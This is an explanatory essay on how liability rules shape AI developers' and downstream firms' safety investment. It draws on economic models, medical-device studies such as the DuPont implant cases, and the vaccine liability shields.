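*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model with one developer and several competing downstream companies. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the basic version of the model, only the agencies face penalties or lose reputation when this happens.

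The companies act in four steps:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety training.
2. It bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training of its own to add.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

Every company looks ahead, so the developer chooses its training knowing how it will affect the fees.

An agency's cost of serving a customer, before the fee, is

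c = a + b / n^β

Here n is the total amount of safety training behind the agency's chatbot, a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b is the extra cost of accidents at one unit of training, and β measures how quickly more training reduces that extra cost. If b is $8 and β is ½, the extra cost per customer is $8 with one unit of training, $4 with four and $2 with sixteen. Tsoy takes this shape from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data grows.

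The developer's training helps every agency, but it suits each agency's business less well than training on the agency's own data. Tsoy therefore raises the amount of the developer's training to a power between 0 and 1 before adding the agency's own. If the power is ½, 25 units of training from the developer help an agency as much as 5 units of its own.

A hypothetical example shows why the developer may invest too little. Suppose ten agencies each want a total of 8 units, the model starts with one unit, and each additional unit costs $1, whoever adds it. The cheapest plan for the industry is for the developer to bring the model up to 25 units, which are worth 5 to each agency, and for each agency to add 3, at a total cost of $54. But if the developer and the agencies have equal bargaining power and agree on subscription fees, the developer captures only half of what its training saves the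 agencies, so it stops at 6.25 units. Those are worth 2.5 to each agency, so each adds 5.5 of its own, and the total cost rises to $60.25.

The chatbots are equally safe under both plans, because the agencies make up the difference. The developer's underinvestment wastes about $6 on duplicated work. A rule that forced the developer to provide 25 units would save that money without making any chatbot safer. Underinvestment makes the product less safe only when the developer should do so much training that the agencies don't need to add any.

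An agency that cuts its accident costs can take customers from its rivals, so competing agencies generally do more safety work than would maximise the industry's joint profit. But competition also reduces the profits that pay for that work, and each additional rival lowers the amount of safety an agency wants to buy.

### What changes when victims can sue the developer

In an extension of the model, Tsoy makes the developer liable too. This version covers only fees charged per token, a small unit of text. The developer now loses money when an agency is careless, so the two bargain over the agency's safety work as well as the fee.

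If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the developer, the fee rises to match, as in the $10 and $13 example. Safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same. In Tsoy's analysis, rival developers would push fees down but would not change the companies' investment.

New liability for harm that nobody paid for before has two opposing effects on safety investment. It encourages investment by making accidents more expensive. But it also makes each sale less profitable, so companies sell less and have less to gain from investing in safety to lower the cost of each sale.

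In Tsoy's formulas, the companies' incentive to invest depends on the product of two amounts. The first is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the costs that training cannot reduce. The second is the accident cost that training can reduce. If these are $60 and $2, the product is 120. Adding $1 of liability for accidents that training can prevent raises the product to 180 (60 × 3), so investment rises. Adding $3 of liability for accidents that no training can prevent instead lowers it to 114 (57 × 2), so investment falls.

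About 11 cents of preventable liability on top of the $3 would cancel the fall. The fall also can't get much larger in the model, because Tsoy assumes that AI saves the agencies only a modest amount, and they would stop using it if the new liability exceeded that saving. Heavy liability for unpreventable accidents is therefore more likely to drive companies out of the market than to make those that stay much less careful.

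Under the formulas, as long as the agencies still do some safety work of their own, new liability for the developer changes how much it requires of them but not how much training it does. A legislature that made developers liable in the hope of better foundation models might therefore get more carefully built wrappers instead. Even that depends on the developer negotiating with its customers, which is practical with a large bank but hardly with thousands of small API users.

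Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lower-impact errors that decline predictably with more training. The results therefore apply to a chatbot's bad legal advice, but not to a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Tsoy derives them from assumptions and does not test them against how AI companies behave. The most important assumption for liability may be that the agencies know how much safety training the developer has done before they agree on a fee.

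### When customers cannot see how safe the model is

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, drop that assumption. In their model, an expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one that may injure the patient. An AI system advises her, but it sometimes hallucinates, meaning it gives a confident answer based on false information. When it does, its advice is no better than a coin toss. She can pay to check the advice, which exposes some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the system more accurate than the technology it can already use for free, but nobody else can see how much it spends.

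If only the doctor is liable, the developer spends nothing on extra accuracy, because it owes no damages and the doctor won't pay more for an improvement she cannot see. If the developer is liable, it does invest in accuracy, but a doctor who follows the system's advice owes nothing and so has less reason to check it.

The table is calculated from De Chiara and colleagues' illustrative figures. The risky treatment is worth 4 to the doctor and would injure 30% of patients if she gave it to everyone. An injury costs the patient 20 and the doctor 4 in lost reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the system does not hallucinate, and net value is the value per case after subtracting all costs and harm.

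| Accuracy without extra investment | Who is liable | Accuracy after investment | Doctor checks favourable advice? | Chance of injury | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Doctor | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Doctor | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |

At 50% accuracy, the doctor's checking is worth more than the developer's investment, so it is better to make the doctor liable. At 80% it is better to make the developer liable, and with these figures the change comes at about 65%. Above about 89%, even a liable doctor stops checking, so making her liable achieves nothing. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that liability for the operator (here, the doctor) can be the better rule only if it induces the operator to check, and that liability for the developer is always better once the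 technology is accurate enough.

"Better" here means a higher net value. At 80%, patients are almost three times as likely to be injured when the developer is liable, but that rule still has the higher net value because the doctor saves the cost of checking and gives more patients a treatment that helps them. The calculation assumes that money can fully compensate for an injury. Someone who doubts that money can make up for a death would want doctors to remain liable for longer.

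With these figures, the doctor's concern for her reputation is too weak to make her check when the developer is liable. If she had more to lose, she might check anyway or refuse to use the system.

A compromise rule would make the developer pay only if the doctor checked. This encourages checking, even where it is wasteful, but courts would need proof that she checked. The rule also fails once the system is accurate enough that doctors stop checking, because the developer then escapes liability and has no reason to invest.

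In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability between the two companies changes only the fee, while in De Chiara and colleagues' model it changes how accurate the system is and whether anyone checks it. The results differ largely because of what the customer can see. De Chiara and colleagues find that if doctors could observe the developer's investment, making doctors liable would lead both sides to act efficiently. Real customers have partial information. A bank can run thousands of tests before it signs a contract, while a small clinic probably knows little beyond the model's general reputation.

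An indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's legal losses, can partly replace that knowledge. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that when Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright suits over its AI's output, it also gave itself a reason to prevent infringement. Customers could then expect Microsoft to invest in prevention without having to inspect its work.

### When the downstream company is a start-up without assets

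Both models assume that every company can pay what it owes. In an earlier version of their paper, De Chiara and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the best rule would change if either party couldn't pay damages. This is a realistic worry for AI start-ups. Character.AI, which Garcia sued, has since filed for bankruptcy, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

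Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets builds a health chatbot on a developer's API. Each year there is a 1% chance of an accident that causes $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, but the start-up expects to pay only $20,000 (1% of its assets). A safety measure costing $50,000 would halve the risk but save the start-up only $10,000, so it will not buy the measure or pay the developer to provide it.

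If the developer is liable for the full harm, the measure saves it $100,000 and is worth buying. The developer can also recover the damages it still expects to pay by raising the API fee. The start-up then pays a little each year towards damages that it could never afford after a disaster.

Tsoy's result that moving liability makes no difference therefore does not hold here. No company faced $180,000 of the $200,000 cost before, so moving liability works mostly like adding new liability. It raises safety investment if training can prevent the accidents.

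In the same example, a developer that sold the health chatbot itself would expect to pay $200,000 a year in damages. If victims can sue only the start-up, selling it API access instead cuts the two companies' combined expected damages by $180,000 a year, a saving they can share. Limiting liability to the downstream company therefore gives developers a financial reason to leave risky products to companies that cannot pay the full damages.

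De Chiara and colleagues' example also changes if the operator can pay only half of the damages. At 50% accuracy, the operator would stop checking, and the developer would still have no reason to invest. The chance of injury would be 7.5% and the net value 0.60. Making the developer liable would lower the chance of injury to 5.5% and raise the net value to 0.99, so it would now be the better rule even for the less accurate system.

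Hay and Spier, in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied the same problem for ordinary products. If customers can pay for the harm they do to others, the most efficient rule is to hold only them liable. If they cannot, and are otherwise alike, it is better for the customer to pay first and the manufacturer to pay the shortfall. In the example, the start-up would pay $2 million and the developer $18 million, so the start-up would still have something to lose.

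That rule works less well when customers differ in wealth, or when their willingness to pay for a product is linked to the harm they do with it. Both are probably true of AI start-ups. A developer that charged them all the same API price would make careful start-ups pay for the accidents of reckless ones, and might lose the careful ones as customers.

### When the victim has no contract with anyone

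FindLaw's reference article on product liability explains why economists often expect prices to account for accident costs. Sellers add their liability costs to the price, so customers, as the potential victims, pay for their own protection. But some people whom an AI system could harm did not buy it, such as a patient whose doctor consults one or a pedestrian hit by an AI-controlled delivery robot.

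If the law makes nobody pay for such people's injuries, the $4 of expected harm in the first example affects neither company's costs, apart from any damage to their reputations. Prices pass on only costs that some company already bears. De Chiara and colleagues find that no liability combines the faults of the other rules, because the developer does not invest and only concern for reputation or patients restrains the doctor.

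Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. In an extension that includes this harm, more safety training makes the product cheaper to supply, so companies sell more of it, and the extra use causes more of the accidents that training cannot prevent. If those accidents cause most of the harm, the best amount of training can be lower than if the harm were ignored, and selling less of the product would help victims more than further training would.

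Contracts between the companies don't ensure that victims are fully compensated either. Suppose the start-up has promised to cover all of the developer's losses from the health chatbot, and the $20 million accident happens. If the victims can sue the developer, they can collect the full amount, and the developer can recover at most $2 million from the start-up. If they can sue only the start-up, they share $2 million and the developer pays nothing.

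## Statistical studies of liability and innovation in manufacturing and medicine

In theory, liability can either encourage or discourage research, so economists have used data on American manufacturers and medical device companies to estimate its net effect. In two of the main studies, innovation was higher where liability was higher, while in two others a wave of lawsuits was associated with less innovation. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo carried out three of these four studies, all three on medical devices, so the evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests.

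### Research spending by manufacturers

Viscusi and Moore compared product liability insurance costs with research intensity, which is research spending as a share of sales, at large US manufacturing firms in several industries. Their data run from 1980 to 1984, according to *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, a Brookings essay by Galasso and Luo. Higher liability costs were associated with more innovation where those costs were low or moderate, but with less where they were very high. At the average level of liability costs, research intensity was 15% higher than it would have been without them, so a company that would otherwise have spent 4% of its sales on research would have spent 4.6%.

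The link was stronger for research into products than for research into manufacturing processes. This fits the idea that companies were redesigning products to avoid suits over design defects, which had become more prominent in American courts. A cheaper way to make the same ladder, for example, would not prevent such a suit.

The main weakness is that Viscusi and Moore compared different companies instead of following companies whose liability changed. A company that invents many new products may pay high premiums because insurers are wary of unfamiliar products. Research would then be raising liability costs, and the data would look much the same. The stronger link with product research doesn't rule this out, since new products would also worry an insurer. The lower research at very high liability costs is harder to explain by reverse causation, although the industries with the highest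 premiums may have differed from the rest in other ways.

These manufacturers also knew roughly what their liability cost, because insurers charged them for it every year. An AI developer would struggle to tell whether its liability costs are moderate or very high by this standard, because the best-known chatbot cases have settled or are still pending.

### Doctors' liability and the market for devices

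A change in the law makes it easier to tell cause from effect. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo studied states that capped noneconomic damages between 1985 and 2005. These damages compensate for losses such as pain and suffering, rather than medical bills or lost wages. They often make up a large part of an award, so a cap reduces what doctors can expect to pay for malpractice.

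Galasso and Luo used inventors' addresses to assign patents to states, then compared states that passed caps on damages with states that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in a group affected by a new rule and subtracts the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Suppose inventors in one state file 100 device patents a year before a cap and 103 after it, while those in a similar state without a cap go from 100 to 120. Without the cap, the first state would probably also have reached 120, so the estimated effect is a fall of 17, or about 14%. The method works only if the two states would have followed the same trend without the cap.

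States that capped malpractice damages had an estimated 14% or so less patenting in medical instruments, so reducing doctors' liability reduced innovation. The economists' explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that help them avoid mistakes, such as monitors and diagnostic equipment. When a cap reduces that fear, doctors buy fewer of these devices, and inventing them becomes less profitable. A cap also makes doctors more willing to try risky new devices, but on average this effect was smaller.

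Two details support that explanation. Patents fell much more in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, than in dentistry and optics, where the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. Patents for nonmedical measuring instruments did not fall, so a general slump in invention in those states is an unlikely cause. The study's main weakness is that legislatures choose when to pass caps, and may do so when other things are changing in local medicine.

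Device companies sell across the country, so a cap in one state should hardly affect their plans. Galasso and Luo found that much of the 14% fall came from inventors who were practising doctors in the state. The result is therefore probably less informative about how a national company chooses its research projects, and an AI developer is more like a national company than a doctor who invents devices.

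The study still points to a way that liability could affect AI developers who never pay damages themselves. A hospital that fears malpractice suits has a reason to buy software that catches missed tumours or dangerous drug combinations. If a legislature protected the hospital's doctors from these suits, the hospital might pay less for that software, and developers would have less reason to build it. The argument applies to customers who might be sued, such as doctors and lawyers, but not to a teenager choosing a companion app.

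### How lawsuits against DuPont cut off implant makers

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading US maker of implants that replace the jaw joint. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved its implant in 1983, and it soon became oral surgeons' standard choice. Several years later surgeons began to find that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. In January 1990 the FDA told Vitek to warn surgeons against implanting any more, and in June, facing many lawsuits, the company filed for bankruptcy. Its founder later defended the implants in a paper for the Cato Institute and complained of "predatory lawyers".

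Since Vitek could no longer pay, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic used in the implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of its material, and its total revenue from them was a few thousand dollars. If there were about 100,000 patients, as Vitek's founder estimated, DuPont spent roughly $400 on litigation for every five cents it had earned.

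The law favoured DuPont, because under long-standing doctrines the supplier of a sound, general-purpose material is not liable for what a knowledgeable buyer makes from it. But DuPont's exposure turned out to be legal costs, which these doctrines do little to reduce even when they help a defendant win at trial.

Other suppliers were watching the jaw implant cases, and lawsuits over silicone breast implants were multiplying at the same time. In 1992 Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying companies that made permanent implants. In a January 1993 letter reproduced by Galasso and Luo, DuPont told its customers that the "unpredictable and excessive costs of doing business" with implant makers no longer justified unrestricted sales, and that it would end sales for permanent implants within about a year. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers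 and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the others demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had the insurance and assets to honour them. The withdrawal also hurt makers of pacemakers and heart valves, who had nothing to do with the jaw implants.

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show why a supplier might leave a market instead of raising its price. Suppose a material costs nothing to produce, and different implant makers value it at anywhere from nothing to $1 a unit. Without liability, the supplier earns the most by charging 50 cents, and half of the implant makers buy. If each unit brings an expected liability cost of 40 cents, the best price is 70 cents, and only 30% buy. Once the expected cost exceeds $1, no price is profitable and the supplier stops selling to implant makers.

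Raising the price was even harder in practice. Implant makers could get the same plastic through wholesalers or from other buyers, so DuPont could not easily charge them a higher price. It also did not know which of their devices were dangerous, and negotiating a separate contract with each maker would have cost more than the business was worth. Polymer suppliers earned only about 0.005% as much from implants as from other industries. Tsoy's result that fees adjust when liability moves up the supply chain depends on the parties negotiating, which was hardly worthwhile in this case.

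### What happened to implant patents

To measure the harm to innovation, Galasso and Luo compared patenting in implants with patenting in all other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They sorted 46,645 medical device patents with application dates from 1985 to 1995 into about 2,700 narrow technology classes, and counted a class as an implant class if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants. They excluded jaw and breast implants because the makers of those had other reasons to stop inventing.

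After 1990, implant classes averaged about 0.98 patents a year, 36% less than the expected level of about 1.54. That level assumes that implant classes would have continued to average 0.52 fewer patents a year than the other classes, which averaged 2.06 after 1990. The 36% is a shortfall from this expected level, not a fall from the 1989 level. The shortfall began in 1990 and grew as more suppliers withdrew, and by 1995 it was about four times as large as in the first year.

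The shortage of materials seems to explain the fall in implant patents better than patients' fear of implants or implant makers' fear of being sued. Foreign implant makers faced the same American liability law when they sold in the United States, but they had easier access to suppliers abroad, who worried less about American courts. Their implant patents fell by only about 0.11 per class a year relative to other devices, while the fall among US companies was 0.34 larger. Galasso and Luo also found no significant drop in the number of implant operations, which makes patients' fear a less likely cause.

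The size of the fall in patenting is less certain than its existence. Galasso and Luo put it at about 35% in their Brookings essay and again report a large fall in the published article (2022). But alternative calculations in the article's appendix imply falls of about 27% and 14%, and the lower figure is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. The main calculation assumes that implant classes would have gained the same number of patents as other classes. The alternatives assume the same percentage growth, which adds fewer patents to a class that started smaller. However, Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate for FDA applications, which are closer to actual products than patents are, is a fall of about 50%.

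The lawsuits against DuPont reduced innovation among its customers, but the number of patents on the polymers themselves did not fall, either overall or at DuPont. DuPont still sold its plastics to the car, textile and electrical industries, so it had as much reason as before to improve them.

Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year. This rough figure covers four types of implant and does not fully subtract the injuries avoided. Some of the devices that nobody invented might have failed as badly as Vitek's.

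Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which shields companies that supply materials for implants from liability. A supplier loses the protection if its material is defective or if it takes part in designing, testing or producing the implant. The Act also lets a supplier ask a court to dismiss it from a case early, which addresses the expense that had led DuPont to withdraw. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the Act in five cases and won each time.

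Four or five years after the Act, implant patenting by US companies had returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. The timing suggests that the Act helped, but Galasso and Luo call this analysis only illustrative. Device companies had meanwhile found other materials and offered suppliers stronger indemnities, so patenting might have recovered without the Act. It never rose above its earlier relative level to make up for the shortfall, which suggests that many of the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed.

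### How closely a foundation model resembles DuPont's plastic

Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers could also withdraw. They expect this where a few large companies sell a general-purpose input to many markets, customers are often small enough to go bankrupt, and harm is hard to predict. They think the danger is greater when a technology is young and lightly regulated.

Much of this applies to foundation models. A developer may sell the same model to banks, game studios and health start-ups without knowing much about how each uses it. Suppose therapy start-ups pay a developer $5 million a year for API access, and the developer expects lawsuits over their products to cost it $20 million a year. If it can't identify the reckless start-ups and drop only those, it can still save $15 million a year by banning all therapy products, including those from careful start-ups. It would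 continue its research on the model for its other customers, as DuPont did with polymers. Liability would then have pushed AI products towards low-risk uses without slowing the development of more capable models.

The most important difference is the source of the danger. DuPont sold an ordinary plastic, and Vitek decided to put it in people's jaws. When a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, the foundation model produced the words, even if a downstream company wrote the instructions. The developer therefore has a weaker claim to be an innocent supplier, and a law modelled on the 1998 Act might not protect it if a court found the model itself defective. The developer can also train its model to respond differently to a suicidal user, whereas DuPont had no safer plastic that would have rescued Vitek's design. Lawsuits against the developer could therefore lead to a safer model, rather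 than only causing a shortage as the lawsuits against DuPont did.

A developer that sells access through an API also has more control over its customers than a plastics company. It can check what they use the model for, charge risky customers more and cut off a single offender. Its customers cannot easily buy the same access from a wholesaler. This makes a blanket ban less necessary, but checking thousands of small customers costs money, so a developer may still find a ban cheaper.

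Leaving a market would also cost an AI developer more than it cost DuPont. Implants were a negligible part of DuPont's business, but a developer may earn a good deal from health care or education. If it also sells its own general chatbot, banning health start-ups from using its model would not end its exposure to liability, because people would still ask the chatbot about their medicines. The comparison with DuPont is strongest for uses that bring in little money and could cause serious harm, and weak for uses like coding, which are worth too much to abandon.

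A start-up that loses access to one model can usually try another developer's or download open weights, whereas implant makers had few alternatives, and testing a new material for use inside the body was expensive. Even so, a choice of suppliers is less useful if all of them react to the same court ruling. Most polymer suppliers decided not to risk a lawsuit like DuPont's even though they had never faced one.

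### What companies do while the lawsuits last

DuPont was a supplier, and the lawsuits against it were unusual. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied the more common case in which injured people sue the maker of the product. They followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020 and recorded whether each company applied to the FDA each year to sell a new device in each of about 2,000 categories. They matched these records to 37 mass litigations, in which a single federal judge handles the early stages of many similar suits. The 37 litigations included 215,483 cases against 16 of the companies.

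Without active litigation, a company had about a 37% chance of applying for at least one new device in an affected category in a given year. During litigation, the chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or 40%. Competitors that sold the same type of device but were not defendants also became less likely to apply, by about 6 percentage points.

A company involved in litigation over one type of hip implant did not significantly reduce its applications for other types. Applications in the affected category recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended. Defendants did not file fewer patents during these years and may have filed more. They seem to have kept inventing but put off selling the results.

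Companies may wait partly because a plaintiff's lawyer could use a redesigned product as evidence that the old design was defective. States differ on whether courts allow this, and defence lawyers advise companies to think carefully before changing a product during a lawsuit. The data fit this explanation, because applications stayed low throughout the litigation, however long it lasted, even after a company had had time to develop something safer. The typical mass litigation lasted about seven years, so patients may have waited a long time for better devices.

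The devices that defendants introduced during and after litigation appear to have been safer, since they later drew fewer reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Among devices introduced during litigation, the share of reports that involved an injury or death was 21 percentage points lower than for earlier devices. Defendants also devoted more of their patents to safety during the litigation. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many of each device were in use, so lower sales could explain some of the fall in reports. Doctors may also have avoided using a notorious type of device on their sickest patients.

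The study's main weakness is that a dangerous technology could cause both the lawsuits and the fall in applications. If a type of implant turns out to be a dead end, companies will stop developing it whether or not anyone sues. Galasso and Luo allowed for safety reports and product recalls, and the result barely changed. But when they compared only a company's most closely related devices, the effect of litigation shrank to about 10 points and the evidence for it weakened.

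They therefore looked for something that changed the number of lawsuits without changing the devices, and found it in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. This 2008 Supreme Court decision concerned preemption, the rule by which federal law displaces state law, including state tort claims. The court held that people could not bring state claims over device features, usually including the design, that the FDA had reviewed under its strictest procedure. The decision gave no such protection to the many devices that reach the market by an easier route, in which the maker shows only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

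After the ruling, the yearly chance of litigation over strictly reviewed devices fell by about 3 percentage points relative to risky devices that went through the easier route. Before 2008, a company in litigation over a strictly reviewed device was 12 percentage points less likely to apply for a new one, but this difference disappeared after 2008. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining lawsuits were more often about manufacturing defects, which give a company less reason to avoid changing its designs.

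They also used the ruling to estimate how much litigation by itself reduces applications, and got a fall of 141 percentage points. A probability can't fall that far, although the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of about 31 points. *Riegel* also made future lawsuits less likely for every strictly reviewed device, so it could have encouraged even companies that had never been sued to launch products. The estimate would count that encouragement as an effect of the drop in actual litigation. *Riegel* is good evidence that preemption reduces lawsuits and fair evidence that lawsuits delay products, but it can't show by how much.

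Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept 5.8 million reports of device problems out of its public database, which made another test possible. Reports made litigation more likely only when lawyers could find them, and comparing public with hidden reports again linked litigation to fewer new devices. A law requiring AI companies to publish their safety incidents might similarly increase their liability exposure, even if the tort rules stayed the same.

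Few AI developers could hold back a flagship model for seven years while rivals improved theirs, but a developer might delay changes to a separate product, such as a companion app. It may have the same reason to wait as a device maker, because a plaintiff's lawyer could cite a new safety filter as proof that the developer should have added it earlier.

### Why all four results can be true

One AI developer could behave in all four ways in the same year. It could spend more on safety research because it expects lawsuits, sell error-checking software to hospitals whose doctors fear malpractice claims, bar therapy start-ups from its API, and hold back a redesigned companion app until a trial ends.

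Liability is more likely to encourage research when research can reduce the danger. The manufacturers Viscusi and Moore studied could redesign their products, and inventors could sell doctors devices that prevented mistakes. DuPont had no such option, and its legal costs were thousands of times larger than its sales to Vitek. This puts DuPont at the high end of the range Viscusi and Moore studied, where they also found that liability reduced innovation.

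Liability also affects companies differently before and after they are sued. A company that expects lawsuits can still avoid them by making a safer product, while a company already in court has to consider how a new product will look to a jury. Galasso and Luo point out that the first effect depends on the second, because lawsuits that did not harm defendants would give companies no reason to be careful. In the data on 45 device companies, only 0.4% of observations (each covering one company in one category in one year) involved active litigation. The prospect of a lawsuit can influence all the others, so even a small increase in research across the industry could outweigh a 40% fall in applications among the few defendants.

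The studies also measured different stages of innovation. Viscusi and Moore looked mainly at research spending, the study of malpractice caps counted patents, and the study of mass litigation counted applications to sell new devices. These measures can move in different directions. During the mass litigations, patent counts alone would have shown no harm to innovation, while application counts alone would have missed the extra work on safety.

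## What happened when vaccine, drug and aircraft makers were shielded

After lawsuits drove plastics suppliers away from implant makers, Congress gave the suppliers a liability shield (a law or doctrine that removes or caps a company's liability). Congress has also shielded makers of finished products, including vaccines and small aircraft. Vaccine prices then fell, aircraft production recovered, and the main studies found no rise in injuries or accidents. But federal agencies were already checking those products before sale, and no agency does this for most AI models.

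### The whooping-cough lawsuits

In the early 1980s American children received a combined vaccine, DTP, against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The pertussis component could cause convulsions, and parents of children with lasting brain damage sued the makers. Juries did not yet have the research that later found little evidence that the vaccine caused such damage and traced some cases to genetic epilepsy. A 1985 article in *Regulation* magazine describes a $1.3 million verdict based on the argument that the country should use a different vaccine, which Eli Lilly had made and then abandoned. Plaintiffs make a similar argument when they say that a chatbot should have had a safer design.

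*The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) shows how much the lawsuits raised the price of the DTP vaccine. It builds on work by the economist Richard Manning, who compared DTP with DT, which lacks the pertussis component. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents, in 2008 dollars. The gap stayed about the same until 1982, when lawsuits began to multiply, and reached $14.58 in 1986. The pertussis component cost almost nothing to produce, so liability accounted for nearly 96% of the price of DTP.

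Vaccine makers could raise their prices more easily than DuPont could, but some left the market anyway. In 1984 two of the three commercial suppliers of the DTP vaccine stopped selling it, and federal health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses. Higher prices may not have been enough to keep them in the market because they couldn't predict what lawsuits would cost. A company can add a known cost to its price, but it will struggle to set a price if next year's lawsuits might cost $10 million or $1 billion.

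### The 1986 Act and its compensation fund

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up a no-fault compensation programme that began in October 1988. An injured person does not have to show that the maker was careless or that the vaccine was defective.

A tax on each dose pays for the fund, and makers can pass it on to buyers. At first the tax reflected each vaccine's expected liability cost, so it was $4.56 for DTP and 6 cents for DT. In 1998 Congress replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. A maker therefore can't lower its tax by developing a safer vaccine against the same disease.

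A family must claim from the fund before it can sue the maker. A special master, an official of the US Court of Federal Claims, decides the claim. A published table lists injuries linked to each vaccine and how soon after the dose they must appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the family must prove that it did. The fund covers medical costs and lost earnings, but it pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering or for a death. It also pays the family's lawyers, often even when the claim fails.

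A family that accepts the decision gives up its right to sue, and one that rejects it can sue only on limited grounds. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. Families can still sue over a badly made batch and can bring some claims over inadequate warnings, for example if the maker hid information from the FDA. A similar shield for AI would block many of the current chatbot suits, which are largely about missing safeguards.

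Legal costs are much lower under the fund than they were in the courts. Manning estimates that before the Act, companies spent between $7 and $22 on legal and administrative expenses for each dollar that reached an injured patient. Philipson and colleagues calculate that from 1989 to 2009 the fund paid patients about $2.3 billion and lawyers about $140 million, or 6 cents for each dollar of compensation. This excludes the cost of running the programme.

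### The broader shield for Covid-19 vaccines

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, or PREP Act, gives companies much more protection. Once the health secretary issues an emergency declaration, those who make, distribute or administer the listed vaccines, drugs and tests are immune from almost all injury claims. The main exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which is hard to prove. The first Covid-19 declaration took effect in February 2020, and in December 2024 the government extended it to the end of 2029.

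People injured by these products can apply to a separate taxpayer-funded programme. They generally have one year to apply, and the programme doesn't pay for pain and suffering or legal fees. By mid-2025 it had paid a few dozen of more than 10,000 Covid-19 claims.

Several companies developed Covid-19 vaccines within a year, knowing that the PREP Act would protect them from most liability. But governments also paid for trials and promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of doses, so it is hard to tell how much the liability shield contributed.

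In 2025, Republican members of Congress introduced bills to repeal both shields. The no-fault programme for childhood vaccines was still taking claims in July 2026, according to CBS News' *Vaccine court* (2026). *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a federal plan from October that includes a new research clinic, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. More reports could lead to more claims even if liability law stays the same, since public reports of device problems made litigation more likely in Galasso and Luo's data.

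### What the 1986 Act did for research

In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), Finkelstein studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable: the 1986 Act, a 1991 federal recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, would pay for flu vaccination. Finkelstein compared research on the affected vaccines with research on vaccines for up to 26 other diseases.

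Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each affected disease. Afterwards they started about 1.2 more a year than the trend for other diseases would predict. Finkelstein calls this a 2.5-fold increase, meaning that the extra trials were about 2.5 times the earlier number. The rise began about a year after each policy and lasted through 1999, when the data end.

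Only one of the three policies, the 1986 Act, was a liability shield. In an earlier version, *Health Policy and Technological Change* (2003), Finkelstein estimated that the Act added about 0.8 trials a year for each disease, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 for the policies that enlarged the market. The vaccines covered by the Act had fewer trials to begin with, so the extra 0.8 was still about twice their earlier average.

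Individual vaccines differed widely from that average. The table combines Finkelstein's trial counts with the original tax rates that Philipson and colleagues report, which are a rough measure of how much liability makers faced for each vaccine.

| Vaccine | Expected liability cost per dose, 1988 | Trials started per year, 1983–86 | Trials started per year, 1987–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough (in DTP) | $4.56 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
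| Diphtheria and tetanus | $0.06 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | $4.44 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Polio | $0.29 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Trials of diphtheria and tetanus vaccines increased more than trials of measles vaccines, the opposite of what we would expect if lower liability were enough to encourage research. This is partly because Finkelstein counts a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease, so a new version of DTP appears in both of the first two rows. Most of the response to the Act therefore seems to come from attempts to improve one product, the whooping-cough vaccine. That vaccine had drawn many lawsuits and had obvious room for improvement, whereas companies already had very good vaccines for the other diseases.

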